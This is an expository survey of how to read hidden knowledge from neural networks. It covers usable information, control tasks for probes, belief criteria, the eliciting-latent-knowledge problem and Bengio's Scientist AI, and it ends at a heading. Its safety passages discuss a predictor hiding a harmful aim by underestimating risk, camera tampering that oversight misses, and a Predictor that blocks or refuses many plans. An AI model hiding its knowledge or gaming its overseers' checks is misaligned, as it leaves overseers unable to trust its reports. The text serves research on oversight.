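Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned reading cost into a quantity that researchers can measure. They describe a reader by a set V of prediction rules that it is able to apply. The reader receives X, tries to predict Y, and pays the usual penalty of −log of the probability it gave to the right answer. Its remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule f in V achieves:

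H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[X](Y)], taken over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The symbol ∅ means the reader receives nothing. So usable information is how much X improves the reader's best score. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose X consists of two independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and Y is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A linear reader computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and gives Y = 1 a higher probability when the score is higher. It needs low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and high scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the scores in each pair add up to the same total, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so raising the total for one pair raises it equally for the other. The reader's lowest average loss is 1 bit, which it gets by assigning Y = 1 a probability of 50% every time. Its loss would be the same with no input, so the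 usable information is zero.

A reader that can also multiply the bits can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals Y in all four cases. If the network computes the product and stores it as a third activation, a linear reader can compute Y without multiplying the bits itself.

| What the reader receives | Mutual information with Y | Usable by a linear reader | Usable by a reader that can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
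| The two bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The two bits and their product | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Xu and colleagues describe this increase as a violation of the data-processing inequality. That is a little misleading, because the inequality concerns mutual information, which stays at 1 bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so the encrypted and original versions carry the same information about the sender's plans. But a program that reads ordinary English can extract almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

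Xu and colleagues show that, for a reader that fits a linear regression with a fixed error variance, usable information equals R² times the total variance of Y. The R² of 0.985 that Ray and colleagues reported in the belief-state experiments therefore measures how much information a linear reader can use. If R² had been low, a different reader might still have done better. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and low usable information. In RRXOR, for example, a layer that held the first two bits without combining them would completely determine the third bit, but a linear regression on that layer would explain none of the third bit's variance.

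Usable information is also an average, but overseers often care about a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a version for individual cases, which can be negative. Suppose the diamond is missing in 10% of cases, and a reader of the predictor's activations gives "missing" a probability of 1% in a case where the diamond is gone. The reader's log loss is 6.6 bits, compared with 3.3 if it had used only the base rate. The activations have increased its loss by 3.3 bits in the case that matters most, even though they may help a great deal on average.

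### How much of the work the probe does

A researcher who trains a powerful probe may be measuring what the probe can learn instead of what the network has computed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. They proposed comparing the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. In their main example, the real task is to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, the network would not have learned to compute them, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity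 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The small MLP in the table has 10 hidden units instead of the usual 1,000.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, usual size | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, small | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

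All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the usual MLP could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorizing. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes low selectivity as a sign that researchers cannot tell whether a probe relied on irrelevant features. It is not evidence that the property is absent.

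The same check would be useful for the coin network. Records of one to ten tosses have only 65 possible combinations of heads and tosses, so a flexible probe could memorize the posterior variance for each. A researcher could shuffle the 65 variances among the combinations and retrain the probe. If it did just as well on the shuffled values, its success on the real ones would show only that the activations distinguish the combinations.

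A good control depends on knowing which shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. The entropy curve in the bijection network from the wind-tunnel experiments could not pass such a test, because its entropy depends only on position and shuffling would change nothing.

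Control tasks also rest on the doubtful assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after finding that its own probe, which other tests had suggested was the most selective, reached 74.5% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's results raise the same doubt. Their linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in ELMo's first layer but about 65% in the second. The probe was the same, so the difference comes from the layers, probably because a word's identity is easier to read in the first. Selectivity therefore measures how well a probe and a representation suit each other. No control can isolate what is in the representation alone, as those who think explicitness depends on the reader would expect.

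### When is a readable quantity a belief?

A thermometer's reading is easy to decode, but few people would say that a thermometer believes anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state of a language model belief-like, all of which can be met to different degrees. The counting network is simple enough to illustrate each one.

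Accuracy requires that the decoded states be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. The counting network does well by this standard. For coins that have landed heads in seven of ten tosses, it forecasts a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, and two thirds of those next tosses will be heads.

Coherence requires a model to give consistent answers when a question is reworded, and to extend those answers to logical combinations such as "A and B". The closest thing to rewording here is reordering the tosses, which doesn't change the network's forecast. To get the probability of two heads in a row, someone has to run the network on the record, run it again with a head added, and multiply the two forecasts. The forecasts from separate runs are perfectly consistent, but no single run contains the probability of the pair. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether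 a model's beliefs must also change over time as Bayes' rule requires, a requirement the counting network would meet.

Uniformity, one of the criteria for belief, requires that one method of decoding work across subjects. A predictor that follows the rule (h + 1)/(n + 2) may not meet this requirement, because it could encode short and long records differently. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that what satisfies it depends on the tools available to the reader. A representation that looks fragmented to someone with a linear probe might look uniform to someone who knew where each piece was.

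Use requires the model to rely on the state, in a role suited to belief, to determine its output. If a researcher changes the stored count of heads from 7 to 8, the forecast should rise from 2/3 to 3/4. But replacing the original record with one head in one toss would widen the posterior over the bias and leave the forecast at 2/3, so the network does not use the posterior's width. By these criteria, the network has something like a belief about the next toss but not about how sure it should be of the bias.

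Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also asks what such a state is about. He wants researchers to describe AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, for example a credence of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads. Most philosophical theories of what a state represents, he writes, appeal to the information the state carries, to its use, or to both. The count of heads carries information about the past tosses, the bias and the next toss, so information alone doesn't determine which of them the count represents. The count's use is a reason to say it represents the next toss, since the output concerns that toss. Neither information nor use gives a strong reason to say that the count represents the bias.

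The urn that produces the same sequences as the coin makes this problem worse. Two networks with identical weights, one trained on coins and one on urns, would have identical activations after seven heads and seven reds respectively. According to the popular view that content depends on a system's environment, one would represent something about a coin and the other something about an urn, and no probe could detect the difference. Chalmers's fallback is "narrow content", which depends only on a system's internal states. Here it might be a credence of 2/3 that the next outcome will be of the first type, which would not include a hidden bias.

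Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are stored. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would lie in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. The forecast of 2/3 is occurrent. The prior is at best dispositional, and an odd case, because the network never activates it as a claim about biases. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, such as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees. The counting network easily meets that standard, but so do many devices that nobody would try to question about what they know.

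### Does the network know more than its input?

If explicitness depends only on how hard information is to read, it isn't obvious that a predictor can contain any explicit knowledge that its input lacks. A reader that includes a copy of the predictor can extract from the raw footage everything that a probe can extract from the activations. For that reader, the tampering is as explicit in the video file as in the network, while for a weak enough reader it is explicit in neither. Inventing a better probe would also increase the network's explicit knowledge without changing its weights. This is a serious objection to any account that lets people choose the reader freely, and it is close to Steiner's complaint that accessibility is not presence.

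The best reply is to choose the network's own later layers as the reader. They exist whether or not anyone has built a probe, and they have fixed weights and a fixed number of steps. In the counting network, later layers turn the counts 7 and 10 into a forecast, but nothing does this for a list of tosses stored on a disk. On this account, a better probe changes only what people can discover about the network. The account also narrows what counts as explicit knowledge. The counting network has no explicit knowledge of the standard deviation of its posterior, even though the activations determine it, because no later layer reads it.

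A critic could object that the input also has a reader, the whole network. That is true, so the input and later layers differ in degree. At the input, all the computation remains to be done, while near the output a single step may be enough. In the XOR example, a last layer that can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs can use the answer only after an earlier layer has computed the product. "Know" then describes how much of the computation the network has finished by a given layer, and a fact can be closer to known in one layer than in another. This gives up a sharp line between knowing and not knowing but keeps a real difference between the network and its input. Because even random weights can make some facts easier to read, researchers would still have to show that training was responsible.

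The weights are another source of difference. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner data to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the AI system but can't interpret the laser readings, so the system may have much better guesses about the shapes of nearby objects. Its weights hold what it learned in training about how shapes produce readings, which the operator may not know and a single scan does not supply. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because it holds the weights fixed and compares only the information in the input and the activations. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system might also do better because it has more computing power, but they set this possibility aside by assuming that every agent makes optimal use of its model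 of the world. That assumption ignores the computation needed to extract a fact, and so removes the difference between a fact the system has worked out and one it merely could work out.

To elicit latent knowledge, overseers also need a reader of their own, and training it takes labeled examples. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from limited data if the reader's set of rules is simple enough, and their guarantee weakens as the set becomes more complex. In the vault, people have labels only for the cases they understand, which favors a simple reader. A very flexible reader might also work out from the footage alone that someone had tampered with the camera, and its correct answers would then be no evidence that the predictor had worked out anything.

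## The view that hidden variables must be made explicit by design

Some researchers propose giving the predictor an output for a hidden fact, or a place for it in its reasoning, and training the network to fill that place. They prefer this to searching a finished network for hidden facts.

### Asking a PFN for its posterior

The simplest proposal concerns PFNs. Müller and colleagues point out that users can reach a PFN's internal posterior only through its predictions, and suggest training the network to output a posterior over the latent variables too. Labels cost nothing here, because the program that generates the training data has drawn every latent variable itself. For the coin, a natural training loss would be

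−log q(y | c) − log q(θ | c)

where c is the record of tosses, y the next toss and θ the bias that the program drew. The first term trains a predictor and the second an inference network. After seven heads in ten tosses, the network should output Beta(8, 4).

TabPFN's latent variable is an entire causal graph, which is harder to output. Müller and colleagues suggest generating the graph piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence, or borrowing methods from research on causal discovery. They cite Reuter and colleagues (2025) as showing that PFNs can learn posteriors over latent variables, and they think that learning to predict and to infer latent variables together might improve both. Evidence for that benefit is limited so far. In the bottleneck experiment on in-context learning, training the summary vector to predict the true latent variable helped on only one task, and only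 slightly.

An extra output also can't provide information that the network doesn't compute. Müller and colleagues trained a PFN with the original architecture on coin tosses and found that it could not approximate the posterior for records containing only heads. Attention takes a weighted average, and the average of ten identical vectors is the same as one of them. The network therefore can't distinguish one head from ten, although the correct forecasts are 2/3 and 11/12. An output for the bias would be computed from the same activations, so it would give the same posterior for both records. One remedy they suggest is to include a vector of zeros in the average. If it gets as much weight as each toss, the average is 1/2 of a toss vector after one head and 10/11 after ten, so the network can recover the count.

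Because the designer knows how the bias produces tosses, anyone can check whether the network's forecasts match what its stated posterior implies. Even if they match, the forecasts may not depend on the stated posterior, since the network could compute each separately from the counts.

The method works only for hidden facts that a designer has put into a simulator. Nobody has a list of true causal graphs for real data tables, or of true diamond locations for videos in which the camera was fooled.

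### Facts named in words

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is trying to do without such labels. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's plan for a system called the Scientist AI. Each of the system's hidden variables is a statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code that is either true or false, and the variable's name is the statement itself. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio contrasted this with ordinary probabilistic models, where a variable gets its meaning from labeled examples. He expects a network that has learned a language to understand a new sentence without examples of that sentence being true or false.

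A preparation step called contextualization first puts every record in the data into one of two forms. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are written as plain assertions, in factual syntax. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source wrote something at a certain time and place. Even "Hello!" can then become a true statement that somebody said it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false, although it is true that he wrote it.

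The Predictor, the system's central network, receives a context x and a statement y and outputs a probability Q(y | x). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior given the whole prepared dataset. It can answer in one pass or with help from a second model, the Explainer.

The Explainer is an amortized network too, but it proposes hypotheses instead of judging them. Given a query, it generates a small set of latent statements that might explain the matter, possibly arranged in a chain or graph. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, draws truth values from those probabilities, and answers the query under each draw. The system averages the results:

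Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k Q(y | x, z_k), with z_k drawn from Q(z | x)

Here z_k is the k-th set of truth values and K is the number of draws. The most important rule for hidden facts is that whenever a record states that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its latent statements. The Predictor then has to give X a probability even in fields where the data contain only people's claims.

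### From a brochure to a probability

Suppose sources disagree about whether compound C lowers blood pressure. A company's brochure says it does, an article from an independent laboratory reports no effect, and a hundred websites repeat the brochure. Contextualization turns them all into communication acts, including the article, because its conclusion is a claim and not a measurement. The Explainer must propose the statement "Compound C lowers blood pressure", and it might add "The websites copied the brochure".

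Suppose also that the claim starts with even odds. The company would print it with probability 0.9 if true and 0.8 if false, so the brochure multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The laboratory would report no effect with probability 0.2 if the claim were true and 0.8 if false, which multiplies the odds by 0.25. If the websites merely copied, they don't change the odds, which come to 0.28, a probability of 0.22. The Predictor's training target is this probability, though it would not necessarily calculate it this way.

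The same probabilities answer other questions.

| Statement given to the Predictor | Probability |
|---|---|
| Compound C lowers blood pressure | 0.22 |
| Another independent laboratory will report that it does | 0.33 |
| The company's next brochure will state that it does | 0.82 |

The top row covers questions about the world, and the bottom row covers questions about what somebody will write. A network trained only to continue text has learned to answer the second kind. In the ELK report's terms, factual syntax is meant to get the direct translator's answer, and the syntax for communication acts gets something like the human simulator's.

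The statement about copying matters because, if the Predictor treated each website as an independent source as reliable as the company, the hundred of them would multiply the odds by about 130,000 and the claim would look certain. Fornasiere and colleagues make the same point with an example in which many web pages declare that the Earth is flat. They expect an ordinary language model to start repeating the claim, while theirs would learn more about the people who make it. In a 2026 interview with Bengio on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host objected that current models already mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but he thinks such models absorb errors that most people share.

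### What fixes the meaning of a statement

In psychology or politics, almost every record is a communication act, so the Predictor gets little or no direct evidence about which factual statements are true. The plan therefore rests on two assumptions that Bengio and colleagues say still need empirical testing. The first is that the models that best explain the data will contain facts about the world, because a single fact can explain what many people wrote in many places. The second is that words will keep their ordinary meaning for the Predictor when they appear in factual syntax in a new field. What the verified theorems and program outputs state about numbers hardly matters for questions about people, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that they are there mainly to teach the syntax.

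Predicting the records doesn't by itself determine what a latent statement means. In the compound example, the Predictor could use the sentence "Compound C lowers blood pressure" with its meaning reversed. It would then give the sentence a probability of 0.78, and give a laboratory report of an effect a probability of 0.2 if the sentence is true and 0.8 if it is false. Its forecast for the next laboratory would still be 0.33, and all its other forecasts about what people will write would stay the same.

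Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words also occur in measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions. A private meaning would have to be consistent with all of them, and the network would need extra capacity to store it as an exception. This reply works well against the reversed meaning, which a single measured drop in blood pressure would contradict.

It works less well against a subtler change, in which the sentence comes to mean that a well-informed person would conclude that the compound works. That meaning also survives translation and respects contradictions, and it is closer to the data, because facts influence what people write mostly through what people believe. If a thief makes the vault's camera play a loop and nobody ever finds out, every witness writes that the diamond is safe, and the diamond's true location does not help explain the records once the witnesses'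 belief is known. The two meanings can be told apart in the data only when the truth later leaves a trace, for instance when the stolen diamond turns up at an auction.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a toy problem in which truth does help prediction. Each training text gives an attribute of one subject and then an attribute of another, and the two are either both true or both false. A model that can detect whether the first is true can better predict the second. When 99% of the texts are true, a model that has already memorized the facts gains 0.056 nats per text this way, which is the entropy of the true-or-false label. It would gain nothing if a falsehood about one subject had no bearing on the next. How much a predictor gains from tracking truth therefore depends on how errors are distributed among texts, and consistent errors can be as useful to it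 as facts. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) likewise notes that language models reproduce common human falsehoods, which it calls consistent with a training objective that "carries no prior toward truth".

After his talk, Bengio was asked which part of the program might prove hardest, and he named this one. He has arguments that the meanings of latent variables should not drift, but he said he could not completely rule out drift, and he suggested comparing the meanings with how a normal language model understands the same words. He and his colleagues also propose tests with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, and pairs of queries that differ only in syntax. These tests should catch a scrambled meaning, but they would probably miss a sentence that had come to stand for informed opinion rather than fact, because an ordinary language model also learned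 its words from what people write. The paired queries would help only where testers know that informed opinion is wrong.

The 80,000 Hours host raised a related doubt that habits learned from mathematics and the hard sciences might fail in other fields. Bengio answered that the Predictor would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1. The exact posterior would do this, but trained networks can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs, as Ko and Domke's did on larger datasets.

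### Confident answers and silence

Bengio claims that one can trust the system's confident answers, but he does not claim to have solved ELK. In the talk he described the Predictor as a classifier with three answers: true if the probability is close enough to 1, false if it is close enough to 0, and otherwise unknown. He argues that with enough data and computing power, a confident "true" will be correct. But in the worst case, the system confidently reports only what people could have deduced themselves and answers "unknown" about everything else it has worked out.

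The paper defines the dangerous kind of error as overconfidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor is overconfident if it outputs more than 0.95 where the exact posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.1. Every such case is an error of more than 0.05, so if training makes errors of that size vanishingly rare among the queries people ask, overconfident answers become vanishingly rare too. This is the whole proof, and it rests almost entirely on the premise about training, which Bengio and colleagues assume. The guarantee also applies to queries overall, not each one, so the Predictor could still be confidently wrong about something as unusual as a clever theft. It also guarantees only agreement with the posterior, which may itself be wrong if the data are misleading.

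Most questions about harm concern uncertain future events, so neither "true" nor "false" would be an honest answer. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. Whether the posterior probability of a theft lies between 0.90 and 0.95 is a definite mathematical question, even though nobody knows whether the theft will happen. An overseer could then forbid any action unless the Predictor assigns high confidence to the claim that the action's probability of harm is below some limit. If the Predictor gave no answer, the overseer would block the action, which could rule out useful actions but would not let a harmful one through.

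Bengio wants the system to maintain several readings of a word like "harm" and to become less certain when they disagree, which raises a serious question about how much it would block. A critic can reply that, on one plausible reading, anything people can't understand is harmful. If the system gives that reading even a modest probability, it will refuse exactly the plans that only an advanced AI could have devised. If designers remove the reading, they need some other way to know which readings are safe to drop. It is also unclear how much Bengio's approach improves on training several ordinary classifiers from different starting points and following the most pessimistic one.

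The asymmetry also depends on what the words mean. If "The diamond is in the vault" has come to mean that informed witnesses would agree that it is, the Predictor can output 0.99 during the looped recording. That answer would be faithful to the posterior for that meaning, but it wouldn't tell the owner whether the diamond is actually in the vault.

### Do the stated reasons do any work?

A system that writes out latent statements might still reach its answers some other way. Bengio and colleagues reply that the statements and the answer must fit together, and that training penalizes the Predictor when they don't. For a single latent statement z, the requirement is

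Q(y | x) = Σ_z Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

In the compound example, this gives 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.33 for the next laboratory's report. A Predictor that answered 0.6 directly would be inconsistent with its stated reasons.

However, a Predictor could satisfy the equation by ignoring z. Suppose it forecasts 0.33 whether it is told that the compound works or that it doesn't. The right-hand side is then 0.33 for any value of Q(z | x), so the stated probability of the claim could be anything. Such a Predictor would not match the exact posterior. Enough evidence linking measured effects to laboratory reports would reveal the mismatch, but a consistency check alone would not. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the explanations as an information bottleneck through which predictions must flow. In the formula, though, the Predictor receives x along with z, whereas the prediction network in the bottleneck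 experiment received only a summary of the examples. A direct answer involves no stated latents. Researchers could tell the Predictor that a latent statement is true, then that it is false, and see whether the forecast moves from 0.8 to 0.2. This would show whether supplying the statement changes the forecast, but not what a direct answer relies on.

Fornasiere and colleagues worry less about where the explanations come from. They compare the Explainer, which they call a generator, to an untrusted prover whose arguments a trustworthy verifier checks. A proof is equally good whether or not it records how its author found the theorem. This approach works well for proofs because each step is easy to check, but a claim about a diamond is checked using another probability from the Predictor, the network whose hidden knowledge was in question.

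Bengio and colleagues concede that stated latents capture only the beliefs the system can put into words, and that other beliefs may remain in the network without ever appearing in an explanation. They argue that safety does not require extracting these. A network with a hidden harmful aim would have to underestimate the risk on many queries in a coordinated way, and they expect such networks to be extremely rare at any given level of loss. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it does not directly favor these networks. They imagine a chatbot that can do a certain harm only if the Predictor misjudges 10,000 separate turns of conversation. If 1% of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

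The errors of a network with a single hidden aim would not be independent, and the theorem doesn't assume that they are. It bounds the risk by the share of dangerous networks at each level of loss and by how much training increases that share, but nobody can yet compute either quantity. Even if both are tiny, the argument is about what the network will do and gives no way to learn what the network has inferred about the diamond.

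### Readable and opaque hypotheses

The remaining objection is that human-readable hypotheses may predict worse than whatever an unconstrained network would use. Some hidden facts, such as the causal graph behind a large table or the stored coefficients of a Gaussian process, have no short description in words. If the best predictor relies on such facts, a developer has to choose between accuracy and legibility.

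Bengio and colleagues answer that their system loses no expressive power. For any beginning of a text, one can form the statement that a given word comes next. The probabilities of these statements, one for each word, are what a language model outputs, so a good enough Predictor can do whatever a language model of the same size does. But the Predictor can give those probabilities directly, in one pass, without any readable hypothesis, so the argument leaves open whether the system's explanations can express as much as the whole system can.

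In the interview, Bengio went further and predicted that the Scientist AI would be more capable than current models, because it would reason in separate steps that people can check, and because causal explanations hold up better when conditions change. The host doubted this, because if it were true, the leading companies would presumably be investing in the idea. Bengio replied that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition kept them focused on small changes to the existing recipe. Neither argument is strong evidence. A demonstration would be stronger, for example one showing that people given the system's hypotheses could predict text, or detect tampering with a camera, much better than before, on problems where opaque networks currently do best.

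The 2026 paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is evaluating the components one at a time at increasing scales. Bengio described two planned comparisons. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would take an existing language model, continue its training with the new objective, and measure whether it becomes less deceptive without becoming less capable. The second comparison is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch.

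In LawZero's early experiments, most of the open-weight models got worse on standard benchmarks after a little additional training of any kind. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. If a model's scores drop after training on stated latents, researchers would therefore need further controls to tell whether making the hidden facts explicit caused the drop.

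## Whether decodable quantities are used and encoded the same way everywhere

The four views disagree first about what happens inside a network that nobody trained to output the hidden fact. If good prediction requires an internal posterior, a probe should be able to read the fact, changing its encoding should change the forecasts, and the same probe should work on every dataset. If a network can predict well without representing the fact, at least one of these tests should fail. PFNs suit these tests because researchers can generate any number of datasets whose hidden facts are known, but two groups that probed PFNs in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether a PFN encodes a hidden fact the same way in different datasets.

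### Regression coefficients in TabPFN

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for the coefficients α and β of the rule z = αx + βy in the activations of TabPFN's second version. They had some reason to expect to find them, because *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) had recovered intermediate quantities of regression algorithms from transformers trained on linear problems.

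Gupta and colleagues first generated many datasets with different coefficients α and β and ran TabPFN separately on each. For each dataset, they joined the activations of all its rows at one layer into a single long vector, then trained one probe to predict α and β from these vectors. The probe did poorly even on the data used to fit it, though they give no score. They then merged the datasets into one large table with an extra column u, whose value determines each row's coefficients. They ran TabPFN once on this table and trained a probe on the activations of individual rows, leaving out the activations for column u. This probe predicted the coefficients accurately on held-out rows, with a sharp improvement at the sixth layer.

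The second result may not show that the network represents α. Suppose the merged table contains three pairs of coefficients, in which α is 2, −1 and 5. A probe could score well by identifying which of the three groups a row belongs to and outputting that group's value, even if nothing in the network represents α. Leaving out the activations for u does not prevent this, because TabPFN's attention moves information between columns. Gupta and colleagues suspect that their probe relied on such "dataset-specific signatures", and conclude that TabPFN has no universal encoding of the coefficients. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's, with a random number assigned to each value of u, could test this suspicion.

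The failure on separate datasets is harder to interpret. If a dataset has 100 rows, with three tokens per row and 192 activations per token, the joined vector contains 57,600 numbers. The fortieth row of one dataset doesn't correspond to the fortieth row of another, so a weight fitted to that part of the vector has no stable meaning. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can also usually fit its training data perfectly, whatever the network encodes. Unless the experiment used tens of thousands of datasets, poor accuracy on the training data suggests a problem with the fitting procedure as much as a fact about TabPFN.

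Gupta and colleagues also found that probes with hidden layers did worse than a linear probe on the merged table, which they take as evidence of a linear encoding. But a probe with hidden layers can represent everything a linear probe can, so its lower score must come from how it trained. The comparison therefore shows only that a linear probe is enough.

### Frequency in seven PFNs

Sharma and colleagues had more success with frequency, which a linear probe decoded with an R² of at least 0.95 in all seven of their PFNs. They generated up to 2,000 sine waves with random phases and frequencies between 0.5 and 5 cycles per second, and gave the network points from each wave as a separate dataset. They then averaged the activations over the positions where the network makes a forecast, which gives a vector of the same length regardless of the number or order of the rows. In each network, a single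 probe worked across datasets, including waves it had not trained on. Each wave had its own frequency, so the probe could not rely on memorizing a short list of signatures.

The pattern is visible even without a probe. In TabPFN 2.5, the distance between the activations for two waves correlated at 0.77 with the difference in their frequencies. Sharma and colleagues repeated this measurement on random functions of one to ten inputs, replacing frequency with a measure of how quickly each function varies. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.88.

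More complicated signals were harder to read. When a wave had two components, a linear probe for both frequencies and both amplitudes had an R² of only 0.50 in one small PFN, and the amplitudes could not be recovered from TabPFN 2.5. One probe can therefore read a simple property across datasets, but not a full description of the process behind the data.

Sharma and colleagues repeated the probing on a network with random weights to find out what training contributed. They used DVA-PFN, a small PFN whose attention weights depend on the examples' inputs but not on their labels. The second quantity in the table is one component's share of a mixture of two waves.

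| Weights | Linear probe, frequency | Linear probe, share | Nonlinear probe, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.998 | 0.997 | at least 0.99 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.64 | at least 0.99 |

The nonlinear probe succeeds on the random network because random weights scramble the points of the wave without destroying them, and a probe with three hidden layers can learn to compute the frequency from the scrambled points. Its success on the trained network is therefore no evidence that training taught the network anything about frequency. The linear probe largely fails on random weights, so its success on the trained network is evidence that training did. In terms of usable information, training made the frequency available to a probe that can only add up weighted activations.

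### Does the network use the frequency?

For the patching experiments, Sharma and colleagues ran a network on two waves, A and B, and replaced part of the activations for A with those for B. They measured the result with a score called the causal effect:

CE = 1 − MSE(patched forecast, forecast for B) / MSE(forecast for A, forecast for B)

MSE is the mean squared error. The score is 0 if the patched forecast is as far from B's as A's was, and 1 if it matches B's exactly. The PFN trained only on decision trees scored 0.68 for the 16 directions most correlated with frequency, 0.06 for 16 random ones, and 0.01 for the 16 least correlated with frequency. The 0.68 is an average over five trained copies of the network, whose scores varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.23).

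The network relies on those 16 directions, but the experiment doesn't isolate frequency. If a patch gave the network B's frequency but kept A's phase, the forecast would have the right frequency but be out of step with B. When the phases are random, its average squared distance from B would be about as large as A's, so the causal effect would be close to zero. An effect of 0.68 therefore means that the patched directions carry much of the information about the wave, including its phase.

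The patch was also made at the last layer before the output, where any direction that varies a lot is likely to affect the forecast. Another of their experiments suggests that this matters. They patched TabPFN 2.5 between pairs of real datasets, choosing 64 of 192 directions only by how much the activations varied along them. In seven of eight pairs, these directions transferred 85 to 95% of the effect of patching everything, compared with 6 to 35% for random directions. The share was 93% in a control pair whose second dataset had shuffled outcomes, so the directions carry the influence of the examples whether or not there is a real pattern to infer. A fairer test for the sine waves would use, as a baseline, directions that vary equally but are unrelated to frequency. Changing only the frequency and comparing the output with wave A redrawn at the new frequency would be better still.

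### Turning activations into a kernel

Sharma and colleagues also built a decoder that converts DVA-PFN's activations into the similarity function, or kernel, of a Gaussian process. They considered stationary kernels, which depend only on the distance between two inputs. By Bochner's theorem, such a kernel is equivalent to a list of frequencies and their strengths.

The PFN processes the dataset once, with its weights frozen. The decoder condenses the activations to one vector and divides the range of frequencies into 50 bins. For each bin it outputs the probability that the data contain a frequency there, the frequency's exact position μ, and its spread σ. It keeps the bins with a high enough probability and adds up one term for each:

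k(τ) = Σ exp(−2π²σ²τ²) cos(2πμτ)

For a wave of 2 cycles per second, the decoder should activate one bin near μ = 2. If σ is small, the kernel is close to 1 at τ = 0.5 and close to −1 at τ = 0.25, so values half a second apart should be nearly equal and values a quarter of a second apart should be opposite. Ordinary Gaussian process software can then use this kernel to make forecasts without the PFN.

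The activations don't contain the kernel's overall scale, because a PFN receives data rescaled to a standard variance. A function and the same function multiplied by two therefore produce identical inputs. The decoder estimates the scale from the original data by dividing the sum of the squared values by the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries.

On five families of functions, forecasts from the decoded kernel had between 1.1 and 2.8 times the squared error of the PFN's own forecasts, so the kernel leaves out some of what the PFN uses. Decoding took about 4 milliseconds, compared with nearly a second for two methods that fit a kernel separately to each dataset. The decoder was trained on mixtures of narrow frequency bands but also worked on smooth functions with no distinct frequency, which is better evidence of a shared encoding than the probe for single sine waves.

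The decoder's success is weaker evidence that the network had already computed the kernel. When Sharma and colleagues gave the decoder activations from a PFN with random weights, its error on one family rose from 0.006 to 0.519. But the decoder was trained on the trained network's activations, and it would probably fail on any network that arranged its activations differently. A stricter control would train a new decoder on the random network, from which the nonlinear probe had already recovered frequency. Sharma and colleagues also trained a version of the decoder directly on the raw data, with its own encoder in place of the PFN. The best of its three training runs was as accurate as the original, but the other two collapsed to a constant answer, so the PFN's activations at least made the decoder easier to train.

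### What could reconcile the two studies

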